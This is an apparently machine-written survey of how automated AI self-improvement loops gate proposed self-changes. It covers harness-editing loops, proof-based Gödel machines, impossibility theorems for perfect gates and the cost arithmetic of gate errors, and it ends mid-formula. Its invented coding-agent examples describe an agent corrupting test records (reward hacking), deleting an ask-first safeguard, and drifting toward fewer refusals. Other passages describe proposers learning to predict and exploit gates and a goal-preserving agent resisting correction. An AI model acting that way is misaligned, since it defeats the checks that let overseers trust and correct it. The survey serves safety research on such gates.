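# Separating harmful from beneficial self-changes in automated AI research loops

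## What a self-change is and how a gate accepts or rejects it

In each cycle of an automated AI research loop, an AI system proposes changes to itself or its successors, called self-changes, and a check determines which ones to keep. The next cycle builds on the result. A self-change may alter a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), the data for the next training run, the prompts and code around the model, or the tests that measure progress.

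*SPLICE* (2026), a paper on evolving prompts, traces the idea of self-change to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is beneficial. Today large language models write the changes, and most loops accept them based on test results instead of proofs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement from 2024 onwards, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

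The check is the weak point because a score can rise for different reasons. The system may have become better at its work, found a way to raise the number without doing the work, or dropped a precaution that was slowing it down. A check based only on the score will accept all three kinds of change, and it is an open question how far a better check can separate them.

### One round of the loop

A round has four steps. First, the proposer, which is a model or agent, writes a change to the system. The loop then tests the changed system, usually by running it on a set of tasks. Next, a gate, which can be a program, a model or a person, accepts or rejects the change. Finally, the next round starts from the changed system if the gate accepted the change, and from the old one otherwise.

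Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is about the smallest useful loop. An AI agent edits one file, which contains all the training code for a small language model. It then trains the model for five minutes and measures the model's error in predicting text outside its training data. If the error fell, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it discards it. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. The code that measures the error is in a second file marked "do not modify". The agent improves another model rather than itself, but the steps are the same as for a self-change. *Rehearse* (2026) adds a judge that ranks the candidate edits before training. Only the best-ranked edits go to training, so an edit can be rejected without being tested.

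Other loops turn the agent on its own harness, meaning the prompts, notes, tools and rules placed around a model whose weights stay fixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, give the full procedure. They run the agent on a set of tasks and group its failures by cause. The same model then reads the grouped failures and suggests several small, distinct edits to its harness. The loop tests each edit separately on two sets of tasks: the held-in set, from which the failures came, and a held-out set, whose records the proposer never receives. Write Δ_in and Δ_out for the change in pass rate on each set, compared with the current harness. The gate accepts an edit if

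Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is greater than 0.

The loop merges all accepted edits into the next version of the harness. If no edit passes, it keeps the current version. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the loop raised one model's held-out pass rate from 40.5% to 61.9%.

The proposer cannot read the held-out tasks, but scores on them help decide which edits survive. Over many rounds, the loop can therefore still drift towards edits that happen to suit those tasks. For this reason, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, set aside a further group of tasks that no gate uses and measure the finished harness on those.

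Some loops keep the parent alongside the child. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds new agents to an archive, and any later round may pick a parent from it.

### What can change, and for how long

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts self-changes into updates to the model and updates to the scaffolding, or harness, around it. Reviewers can read an edited prompt or new code line by line, but the only practical way to find out what a weight update did is to test the new model.

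The changes also differ in how long they last.

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The answer in progress | The agent rereads a draft and corrects it | Until the task ends |
| Weights, adjusted during use | A small update fitted to the current session | Usually the session |
| Prompts, notes, tools and code | A new search tool, or a lesson saved to a notes file | Until a person or a later change removes it |
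| Training data | The model writes its own practice problems and answers | As long as any model trained on them is in use |
| Weights, through retraining | A new version trained on those answers | In that version and in models derived from it |
| Tests and acceptance rules | An edited scoring script | Through every later decision that relies on it |

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. Local improvement revises behaviour within one episode and does not persist. Extra computation used on a hard question is typically of this kind, according to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Persistent adaptation carries a change into later work. Recursive development modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes. The same edit can be of more than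 one kind. For example, a better editing tool persists, and if the agent uses it to write its next self-change, it also alters how the loop produces changes.

### Four changes to a coding agent

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's software and runs in such a loop, scored on the share of test tasks it completes. It proposes four changes (all invented, though each has real counterparts):

- Change A gives the agent a better tool for editing files, so that fewer of its edits fail.
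- Change B corrupts the test record, so that some failed tasks appear as passed.
- Change C deletes a rule that told the agent to ask before deleting anything. The agent no longer waits for replies and really does finish more tasks.
- Change D retrains the model on its own outputs. Its coding scores go up, and it now refuses fewer harmful requests.

All four changes raise the score. Sorting them requires asking whether the gain is real and whether the change is safe. People often treat these as one question.

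Change B fails on the first because it is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this as exploiting omissions or artifacts in the objective. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists a parser, a metadata file and a benchmark script among the things an agent may come across during ordinary work and then exploit. One defence is to forbid changes to tests and evaluation code in the task prompt, as *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) does. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, would go further and keep grading scripts and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's reach. That seems right, since an instruction only works if the agent follows it, but an agent can still exploit a lenient scorer without changing the scorer's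 code.

A score can rise by chance, without any cheating or real improvement. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, and two identical copies each run 40 tasks. The second copy will score higher than the first about 46% of the time, so a gate that accepts any higher score will accept many edits that do nothing. When So and colleagues measured a gate of this type, it accepted 36% of edits that changed nothing. They use a statistical test that can deal with most of the problem. It looks only at tasks where the old and new versions had different outcomes, and checks whether the new version won more of these than luck would explain. If the versions differ on five tasks, the new one has to win all five, which happens by luck once in 32 trials.

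None of this helps with change C. Following the deleted rule took time, so the agent completes more work without it. In a simulated operations service, So and colleagues gave an agent only three steps per task and four written safeguards, including one to ask the owner first. The agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards in place and 100% with none. Measuring success more precisely will only strengthen a gate's evidence that removing such a safeguard improves performance.

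Change D can pass the first question in the same way. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, compared models before and after training on data the models had generated themselves, and safety scores fell for every model tested. This is an example of value drift, a lasting shift in what a system aims at or refuses to do that arises over one or more self-changes. Deleting the ask-first rule also shifts the agent's behaviour, but an engineer who notices can put the sentence back, whereas a refusal weakened in the weights can't be repaired by restoring a line of text.

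So C and D are the hard cases for any filter that uses reward, because the reward is accurate for what it measures. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds the same separation into its formal model of a loop. Each candidate has a usefulness score and a separate authorisation condition, since evidence that an update is useful does not give permission to use it more widely. The authorisation condition covers only the requirements someone has thought to write into it.

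### Kinds of gate and kinds of mistake

Gates come in five main kinds, and many loops combine them.

- A test suite accepts a change if the new system does well enough on a fixed set of tasks.
- A statistical test accepts it only if the improvement is larger than chance would readily produce.
- A reviewing model reads the change, or the behaviour that results, and gives a verdict; at the AI company Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), an automated reviewer built on its Claude model reads proposed code changes before they merge.
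- A human reviewer does the same job more slowly.
- A proof checker accepts a change only if a formal proof shows that it meets a stated condition.

Chen and colleagues rank such signals by strength, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom.

In the working system that *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes, the agent may edit its prompts, tools, skills and notes, but it cannot write to a protected core that holds the scorers and the gate. Each proposed edit must first pass a policy check, which allows changes to at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and requires the protected files to stay byte-for-byte identical. The gate then requires that scores on held-in and held-out tasks fall by no more than 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, and that the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. An edit with a gain above 0.3 goes to a human for review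 instead of taking effect.

This gate should accept the first of the invented changes, the better editing tool (A). The corrupted record (B) fails the policy check if the record is in the protected core, and a suspiciously large jump would send it to a human anyway. The rules allow deleting the ask-first rule (C) unless some of the test tasks penalise unapproved deletions, because it is a legitimate prompt edit that raises success and probably lowers the cost. The gate never evaluates retraining (D) because the editable part contains no weights.

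A gate can go wrong in two ways:

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change (B, C, D) | Wrong acceptance | Correct rejection |
| Good change (A) | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection |

If the gate is treated as a detector of harm, a wrong acceptance is a false negative and a wrong rejection is a false positive. The labels swap if it is treated as a detector of improvement, so "wrong acceptance" and "wrong rejection" are safer terms. The table leaves out edits that have no effect. Accepting one by chance wrongly credits it with a gain but does no harm by itself.

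### Why a mistake in a loop is different

A loop can carry a mistake into its later work, whereas the damage from a chatbot's bad answer stops with whoever acts on it. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same workaround for a permission check. The first uses it once and retains nothing. The second earns a high score with it, saves it as a reusable skill and applies it in later jobs, and a model trained on records of those jobs may also learn the shortcut.

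Inheritance also moves the baseline, because the rule in *Self-Harness* compares each candidate with the current harness. Once the ask-first rule is gone, every later comparison is between two versions that lack it, so the loss never shows up again. Small losses can also add up when each version is compared only with the one before it. A tolerance of 0.03 would allow ten accepted changes in a row to take 0.3 off the score, and five 50% cost increases would multiply the cost by more than seven. Shah and Kathrotia define their acceptance condition relative to the starting harness, which would catch a slow decline in task performance but not the loss of a safeguard that the tasks do not measure.

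The worst case is a change that affects how the loop evaluates later ones. Suppose the gate has accepted the corrupted test record. All later versions inherit inflated scores, and the gate rejects a change that repairs the record because it looks like a drop in performance. Retraining can have a similar effect if the retrained model also writes the next round's training data or reviews the next round's proposals. Gong and colleagues compare keeping one unsafe skill, which affects the tasks that use it, with loosening the procedure that admits skills, which can affect many later updates.

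Ganesan's system keeps a version history so that an operator can roll back changes. But rolling back a harness does not change a model already trained on its outputs.

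## Proofs about whether a perfect gate is possible

Tests only sample a changed system's behavior, but a proof can cover every case. The best-known early design for a self-improving program therefore uses proof as its gate.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One works on the task. The other, the proof searcher, generates possible rewrites of the program and looks for a proof that switching to one of them now would bring more utility than carrying on unchanged. The designer defines utility with a formula, such as the total reward the machine can expect over its remaining life. Its proofs start from axioms describing the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and the utility formula. Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

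A machine that carries on unchanged would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a proof in favour of switching now must also show that waiting isn't better. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that the machine never takes a small gain when it could have waited for a larger one. This holds only relative to the utility formula and the axioms, and the axioms must be consistent.

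The problem from the invented coding agent example recurs in the utility formula. If the formula counts only completed tasks, there could be a valid proof in favour of change C, which deletes the ask-first rule. A proof removes luck from the decision, but it can't make up for a requirement that the designer left out.

Useful proofs are also hard to find. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may miss good rewrites however long it searches. The search can also be very slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries out proof-writing programs and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with its length. In a language with 10 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰, so finding its proof could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program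 alone. This factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, and the machine may later speed up its own searcher, but the initial searcher must first find a proof that justifies the change.

Another problem is that nobody has axioms from which much could be proved about a coding agent's environment, which includes its users and their software. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can be probabilistic and that some proofs are easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher is almost certainly worth the short time it takes. That seems right for speed-ups that don't change the output, but most changes in current loops alter what the agent does.

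### Trusting a successor's reasoning

A rewritten program will usually make further rewrites. To approve it, the current program needs a reason to trust proofs that its successor has not found yet. The natural argument is that the successor acts only on what it has proved and that whatever it proves is true, so its actions will be good.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks the middle step. By this theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" can already prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, and it cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same axioms. It may be able to do so for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

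*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, for agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Letting the agent trust itself causes the opposite problem, which *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls the procrastination paradox. For example, an agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button gets pressed, so the button will get pressed and today's version can leave it. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed.

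The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that agents that reason with probabilities avoid it. They sketch theorems showing that, under certain conditions, an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it maximises expected utility and chooses whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance.

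The conditions are demanding. In the most developed version, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know how good its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent that "never strictly prefers" a change could also still make one that it considers a tie.

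### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, ask when an agent that could rewrite its own goals would want to. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can make any such change at any time, and its choice depends on how it values the future.

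Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Through a bug in the text interface, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it would earn an average of 0.6 per step if it kept its goal and 0.1 if it rewrote the goal and stopped trying to play well. Suppose also that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a constant reward r is worth r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r in total.

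| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either policy, with the same result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will really have | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, because 10 is the highest value any future can have. The ignorant agent is indifferent to a rewrite. It does not consider that a rewrite would change how it plays, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone, because a future self with a different goal would play badly by the agent's present standards.

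Everitt and colleagues prove the general result that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. An earlier result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that change themselves only for a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily, so it rules out an agent gradually getting worse through changes that it thinks make no difference.

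The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do, but nobody knows this for an edit to the weights of a large model. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility depends on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, and it protects the original utility function even if that function is flawed. If the designers made a mistake in it and try to correct it, the agent will resist. An agent that is supposed to learn its goals over time may rewrite itself to stop learning.

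The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with evidence. The realistic chess program won't change its utility function, but it could still change the chessboard software to report wins. Change B, the corrupted test record, is the same kind of tampering, because it leaves the goal unchanged but falsifies the information about whether the agent has reached it. So even an agent that reliably preserves its goals would need a gate.

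### Why no gate is both sound and complete

Everitt and colleagues take it for granted that the agent can evaluate a change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any automatic procedure could do this without error. They treat the current agent p and the proposed agent q as programs. J is the true score, meaning whatever people really want from the agent, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate V reads both programs and must always stop with an answer, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. It is

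- sound if it accepts only real improvements: V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p);
- complete if it accepts every real improvement: J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1.

A complete gate makes no wrong rejections. A sound gate makes no wrong acceptances, and it also turns away edits that do nothing.

They prove in Theorem 1 that no gate is both, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 if the program outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. Take a current agent p that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0, and build a candidate q that contains a copy of the gate. q first runs this copy to find the gate's verdict on replacing p with q. It then outputs 0 if the verdict is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject".

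The gate must answer, so it either accepts or rejects q. If it accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If it rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that programs like q, which contain a description of their own code, exist. The argument also works beyond the toy score, for any J that depends only on what a program does (not on how its code is written), as long as some program scores higher than another. The candidate then imitates the worse program if the gate accepts the candidate, and the better one if the gate rejects it.

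By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to "scores higher than p" when p is held fixed, and Moser and colleagues accept that their Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of it. They add the explicit candidate, which exploits the gate by predicting it, and an extension to searching.

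Theorem 2 shows that no searcher can always return an improvement when the proposer's list contains one, even if it can read the proposer's code. This task looks easier than judging because the searcher only has to find one improvement, not classify every proposal. In the proof, the proposer lists one candidate followed by endless copies of the current agent. The candidate runs the searcher and outputs 0 if the searcher picks it, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks the candidate, the candidate is not an improvement. If it doesn't, the candidate is an improvement, and the searcher has returned either nothing or a copy of the current agent.

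Randomness does not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and, for every pair of programs, gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. Since it always stops, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair. A deterministic program could simulate every run, add up the probabilities of those that accept, and accept the pair if the total is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which is impossible by Theorem 1.

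Repeating a random check makes it more reliable. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) shows that if each run errs with probability at most 1/3, a majority vote over N independent runs errs with probability at most e^(−N/18), or less than 0.4% for 101 runs. But the vote is likely to accept a change exactly when a single run is. Repeated calls to the same reviewing model are also not independent, so voting won't remove a mistake they share.

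Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. A gate that remembers earlier proposals has a bad candidate for each state of its memory. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program in the required sense. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. The suggestion is reasonable, but the theorems do not imply that the person will judge well.

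A gate can trivially be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate because it accepts only changes it can prove are improvements. Moser and colleagues show that, for their score, any gate that requires proofs will miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that program q beats program p may require proving that p never finishes, and no proof system can prove every true statement of that kind.

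### What time limits restore, and what they miss

These impossibility results depend on programs having unlimited running time. Working loops limit running time, as with Karpathy's five-minute training runs, and these limits restore the guarantees in a weaker form.

Let T be the maximum number of steps each agent may run, and let B be the number of proposals. Generating each proposal also has a time limit. The bounded score counts an answer only if it arrives within T steps. A searcher can now run the current agent, run each of the B candidates in turn, and return the first with a higher bounded score than the current agent. Moser and colleagues prove that this procedure always stops, returns only candidates with a higher bounded score, and finds an improvement if there is one among the B proposals (their Theorem 3). The trick candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole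 search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

However, the guarantee applies to the bounded score, and the true score can move in the opposite direction. Moser and colleagues show this with a chain of programs. It starts with an agent that solves six tasks correctly but slightly too slowly for the time limit. Each update makes the agent fast on one task and wrong on another.

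| Round | Correct and in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure, but the agent loses half of its real ability. Nobody has tried to exploit the gate, and no program in the chain refers to itself.

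The example also works with an agent that starts above 0, which is a more plausible candidate for improvement. If we add 94 tasks that every version solves in time, the bounded score rises from 94 to 97 out of 100, which looks like ordinary progress, while the true score falls from 100 to 97.

Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for each round and periodically re-testing with a longer one. By round 3 the two scores agree, so re-testing only the newest version would not reveal the loss. It shows up only when the newest version's score is compared with the original version's under the same longer limit. It is not known how fast such losses could build up if the proposer adapts to the re-testing schedule.

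The true score can never fall below the bounded score, because every task solved in time counts toward both, and the bounded score is rising. This kind of loss is therefore limited to correct answers that were already too slow to count toward the bounded score. There is no such limit when a measure can credit false successes, as in change B, or when the tasks never test a safeguard.

### How far the theorems reach

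These impossibility results all concern the worst case. They rule out a gate that is right about every possible program, and they prove this using a candidate built to contradict the gate. A better file-editing tool, like the one in change A, does not contain a copy of the gate or behave differently depending on the verdict, so the theorems give no reason to think it would be hard to judge. Schmidhuber makes a similar point about Rice's theorem, which covers functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

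Restricting the kinds of proposals allowed may even make perfect judgement possible. Lu studied small logic programs with eight yes-or-no inputs and seven operations, each of which is AND, OR or XOR. That allows 3⁷ = 2,187 programs. The checker compares a candidate with the required output on all 256 combinations of inputs, so it never accepts a wrong program or rejects a correct one. When the checker also returned an input on which the candidate had failed, the search needed about 10 checks on average to find the right program, compared with 1,094 without this feedback. But the method requires a complete specification and a small number of inputs. With 40 inputs, the checker would have to test about a trillion combinations, and most of what a coding agent does has no complete specification to check against.

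The theorems become more relevant as proposers get better at predicting their gates. Moser and colleagues list several ways for a proposer to learn what a gate will accept: asking it directly, watching which proposals pass, or reading the reviewer's comments. Many loops are deliberately designed to provide at least one of these, because feedback helps the proposer. A proposer can find a gate's weak spots without a perfect copy of it, and agents have already tampered with real tests.

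The theorems also don't rule out gates that are good but imperfect, such as one that makes one mistake in every thousand proposals from an actual proposer. The result on random gates concerns the chance of error on each possible pair of programs, including pairs that no loop would produce.

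## What wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cost

A gate that sometimes errs can still be worth using, depending on how often it wrongly accepts or rejects changes and how much harm each kind of error does. The harms are rarely equal. In the coding agent example, rejecting the better file-editing tool (change A) leaves the agent somewhat slower than it could be, while accepting the deletion of the ask-first rule (change C) could cause a customer to lose their data.

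### When to accept an uncertain change

Suppose a gate has finished its tests and puts the probability that a change is harmful at p. Assume for now that every change is either harmful or beneficial. Let C be the cost of accepting a harmful change and G the gain lost by rejecting a good one. Accepting is the better bet when

p × C < (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p < G / (C + G).

If a wrong acceptance is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, a change is worth accepting only when the probability that it is harmful is below 1/(100 + 1), or about 1%. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is 50%.

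Medical statisticians use the same rule. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* starts with a harm ratio of 4 and derives the threshold from it, as 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

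The ratio of 100 is only an illustration, since there are no good estimates of the true ratio for self-changes. Under the same rule, a team that accepts changes with an estimated 5% chance of harm is implicitly assuming that the harm would be at most 19 times as large as the gain.

Many self-changes have no effect, which makes the rule stricter. If q is the probability that the change is beneficial, the condition becomes p × C < q × G. When only 30% of proposals help and C is 100 times G, the limit on p falls from 1% to 0.3% because the expected gain is smaller.

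### How the base rate affects a gate

The probability p depends partly on the base rate, the share of proposed changes that are harmful. Suppose (with invented numbers) a loop proposes 1,000 changes, of which 2% are harmful and the rest good. The gate blocks 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the good ones.

| | Accepted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Good | 931 | 49 | 980 |
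| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 blocked changes, 18 (27%) are harmful. If a wrong acceptance is 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, this is far above the 1% limit, so blocking all 67 is right unless someone can tell the harmful ones from the rest. An engineer who reviewed them might still conclude that the gate is too strict, because most are false alarms. Among the accepted changes, 0.2% are harmful, which is within the limit.

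Suppose a wrong rejection counts as one unit of loss and a wrong acceptance as 100. The gate's 2 wrong acceptances and 49 wrong rejections then add up to a loss of 2 × 100 + 49 = 249. The loss would be 2,000 from accepting every change and 980 from rejecting every change, so the gate is clearly worth having. If a wrong acceptance were 1,000 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the gate's loss would be 2,049, and rejecting every change would be better. The gate and rejecting every change produce equal losses at a ratio of about 465.

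By the same arithmetic, a second reviewer is more useful for rechecking the changes the gate accepted than the ones it blocked, if the reviewer has the same error rates as the gate but makes independent mistakes. Rechecking the 67 blocked changes would rescue about 47 good ones and release 1.8 harmful ones, for a net loss of about 133 units. Rechecking the 933 accepted changes would wrongly block about 47 good ones and stop 1.8 harmful ones, for a net gain of about 133. Appeals against the gate therefore produce a net gain only if the reviewer is much more accurate than the gate. Rechecking accepted changes can produce one even if the reviewer is no more accurate, as long as its mistakes are independent, but it means reading 14 times as many changes.

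Whether to trust a gate depends on the base rate of harmful proposals as well as on the gate's error rates. If 20% of proposals were harmful, the same gate would accept 20 harmful changes and 760 good ones, so 2.6% of accepted changes would be harmful. At a ratio of 100, that is too many for the team to rely on this gate to accept changes. The limit is a base rate of about 9%. The base rate can also change during a run, for example if the proposer learns from past decisions which harmful changes get through.

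### Many rounds, and what rollback saves

If the changes are independent, a 0.2% chance of harm per accepted change gives a 19% chance of at least one harmful change after 100 acceptances, 66% after 500 and 88% after 1,000. The chance passes 50% after about 320 acceptances, which this gate would reach within about 350 proposals, or about four nights at the pace of Karpathy's loop.

Independence is an optimistic assumption, because an accepted change that weakens the gate raises the risk of every later one.

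The damage from a wrong acceptance depends on how long the change stays in place. Suppose a harmful change does 2 units of damage per round. If the team notices after 50 rounds, the damage is 100 units and the limit on p is about 1%. If better monitoring lets the team notice after 5 rounds, the damage is 10 units and the limit rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Money spent on monitoring and rollback therefore lets a team accept more changes with the same gate.

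Rolling back a bad change may throw away good changes that build on it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, point out that restoring a saved version doesn't recover the resources already spent or the opportunities the loop would have had on another path. Restoring the agent also doesn't undo its effects on other systems, such as the deletion of a customer's only copy of a database.

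A team also has to notice the harm before it can undo a change. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system called MOSS that requires a user's approval before it deploys a change and rolls the change back if the new version fails health checks. A health check will catch a crash, but value drift may go unnoticed for many rounds and do more harm as a result.

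Wrong rejections are often reversible too. The proposer can resubmit the change with more evidence, so the loss is a delay and some testing. This is a reason for a gate to have a "not yet" outcome in addition to acceptance and rejection.

### Limiting the total number of mistakes

Regulators of medical software face a similar problem. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) study manufacturers that keep updating a diagnostic program after its approval. Repeated approvals can lower the program's accuracy a little at a time, an effect known in drug development as bio-creep. In their simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple policies with no guaranteed error rate. They propose policies that control either the expected number of bad approvals or the ratio of bad approvals. These policies reduced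 bio-creep without blocking many more good updates.

The choice between a count and a ratio matters in a long loop. In the example above, the ratio of harmful to accepted changes stays at 0.2% while the count grows without limit. Controlling the ratio makes sense if each harmful change does limited damage that the good changes can outweigh. The count matters instead if a single harmful change could do irreversible damage on a large scale.

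Wu and colleagues control the count by giving the loop a fixed error budget for its whole life. With a total budget of 5%, the k-th test may wrongly accept with probability at most

0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The allowed chance of a wrong acceptance is 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is also at most 5%. This holds even if the proposer chooses each change after seeing all earlier results, provided that each test uses valid new evidence.

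The budgeted gate rejects more good changes in later tests. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in which the available gains were small. A gate that used a 5% error rate for every test accepted about 1.3 good changes per run, compared with 0.3 for the budgeted gate. The budgeted gate reduced the share of runs with any wrong acceptance from 3.95% to 0.15%. But almost all the wrongly accepted changes had no effect, and at most one run in 2,000 included a harmful one. By the cost rule this was a poor trade, because the budgeted gate gave up about one good change per run to avoid accepting a useless one in about one run in 26.

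Collecting more evidence can make up for a stricter test. According to a formula in the same paper, a gate's first test needs about 2,400 paired trials to have a 90% chance of accepting a change that raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. The thousandth test needs about 6,300, less than three times as many. The size of the gain matters much more. The number of trials is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so a gain of 1 point needs 100 times as many trials as a gain of 10 points.

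An agent that already performs well has only small gains left to make, and the gate may be unable to confirm them. Cai and colleagues derive the success rate at which this happens for one acceptance rule, which requires gains on failed tasks to exceed the sum of the change tolerated on previously solved tasks and the measurement error. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a combined measurement error of 0.04, the rule can't approve any change once the agent succeeds on about 91% of tasks. More precise measurement raises this limit, as does a rule based on each candidate's actual losses instead of the worst case.

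*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) also allots each successive edit a smaller share of an error budget, and its gate keeps the current version when the evidence is unclear. The statistical parts are well established, but the paper does not prove that the combination is safe. A proposer may exploit any room for error the tests leave, and each accepted edit changes the conditions under which the next is evaluated.

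### Scrivens's two conditions

These budgets limit wrong acceptances but don't guarantee that the loop keeps improving. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can do both forever. At step n the system proposes a change to its weights, which is either safe or unsafe. Write δₙ for the probability that the gate accepts the change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ for the probability that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens requires

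- finite total risk: the sum of all δₙ is finite;
- unlimited total benefit: the sum of all TPRₙ is infinite.

The paper treats safe changes as the positives, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of safe changes that the gate lets through. A harmless edit that achieves nothing counts as safe, and it adds as much to the total benefit as a real improvement does.

The gate can't see safety directly. It computes some features of the change, and safe and unsafe changes can have the same features. To accept fewer unsafe changes, it has to set a stricter threshold, which also excludes more safe ones. Scrivens expresses this as a bound,

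TPRₙ ≤ K × δₙ^β,

where K and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is below 1. Suppose that the gate sees a single score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. Scrivens calls this a separation of 1. The bound is then about 2.72 × δₙ^(2/3).

If δₙ shrinks like 1/n², its sum is finite. But the bound on TPRₙ shrinks like 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite sum, so the second condition fails and the loop eventually stops accepting changes. Scrivens proves that the same happens for every schedule in which δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. The proof does not cover slower schedules such as 1/(n ln² n), and Scrivens acknowledges that the best possible gate may meet both conditions there.

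A second theorem avoids infinite sums and covers all schedules. For N steps, a total risk budget B and a separation Δ, the total benefit is at most

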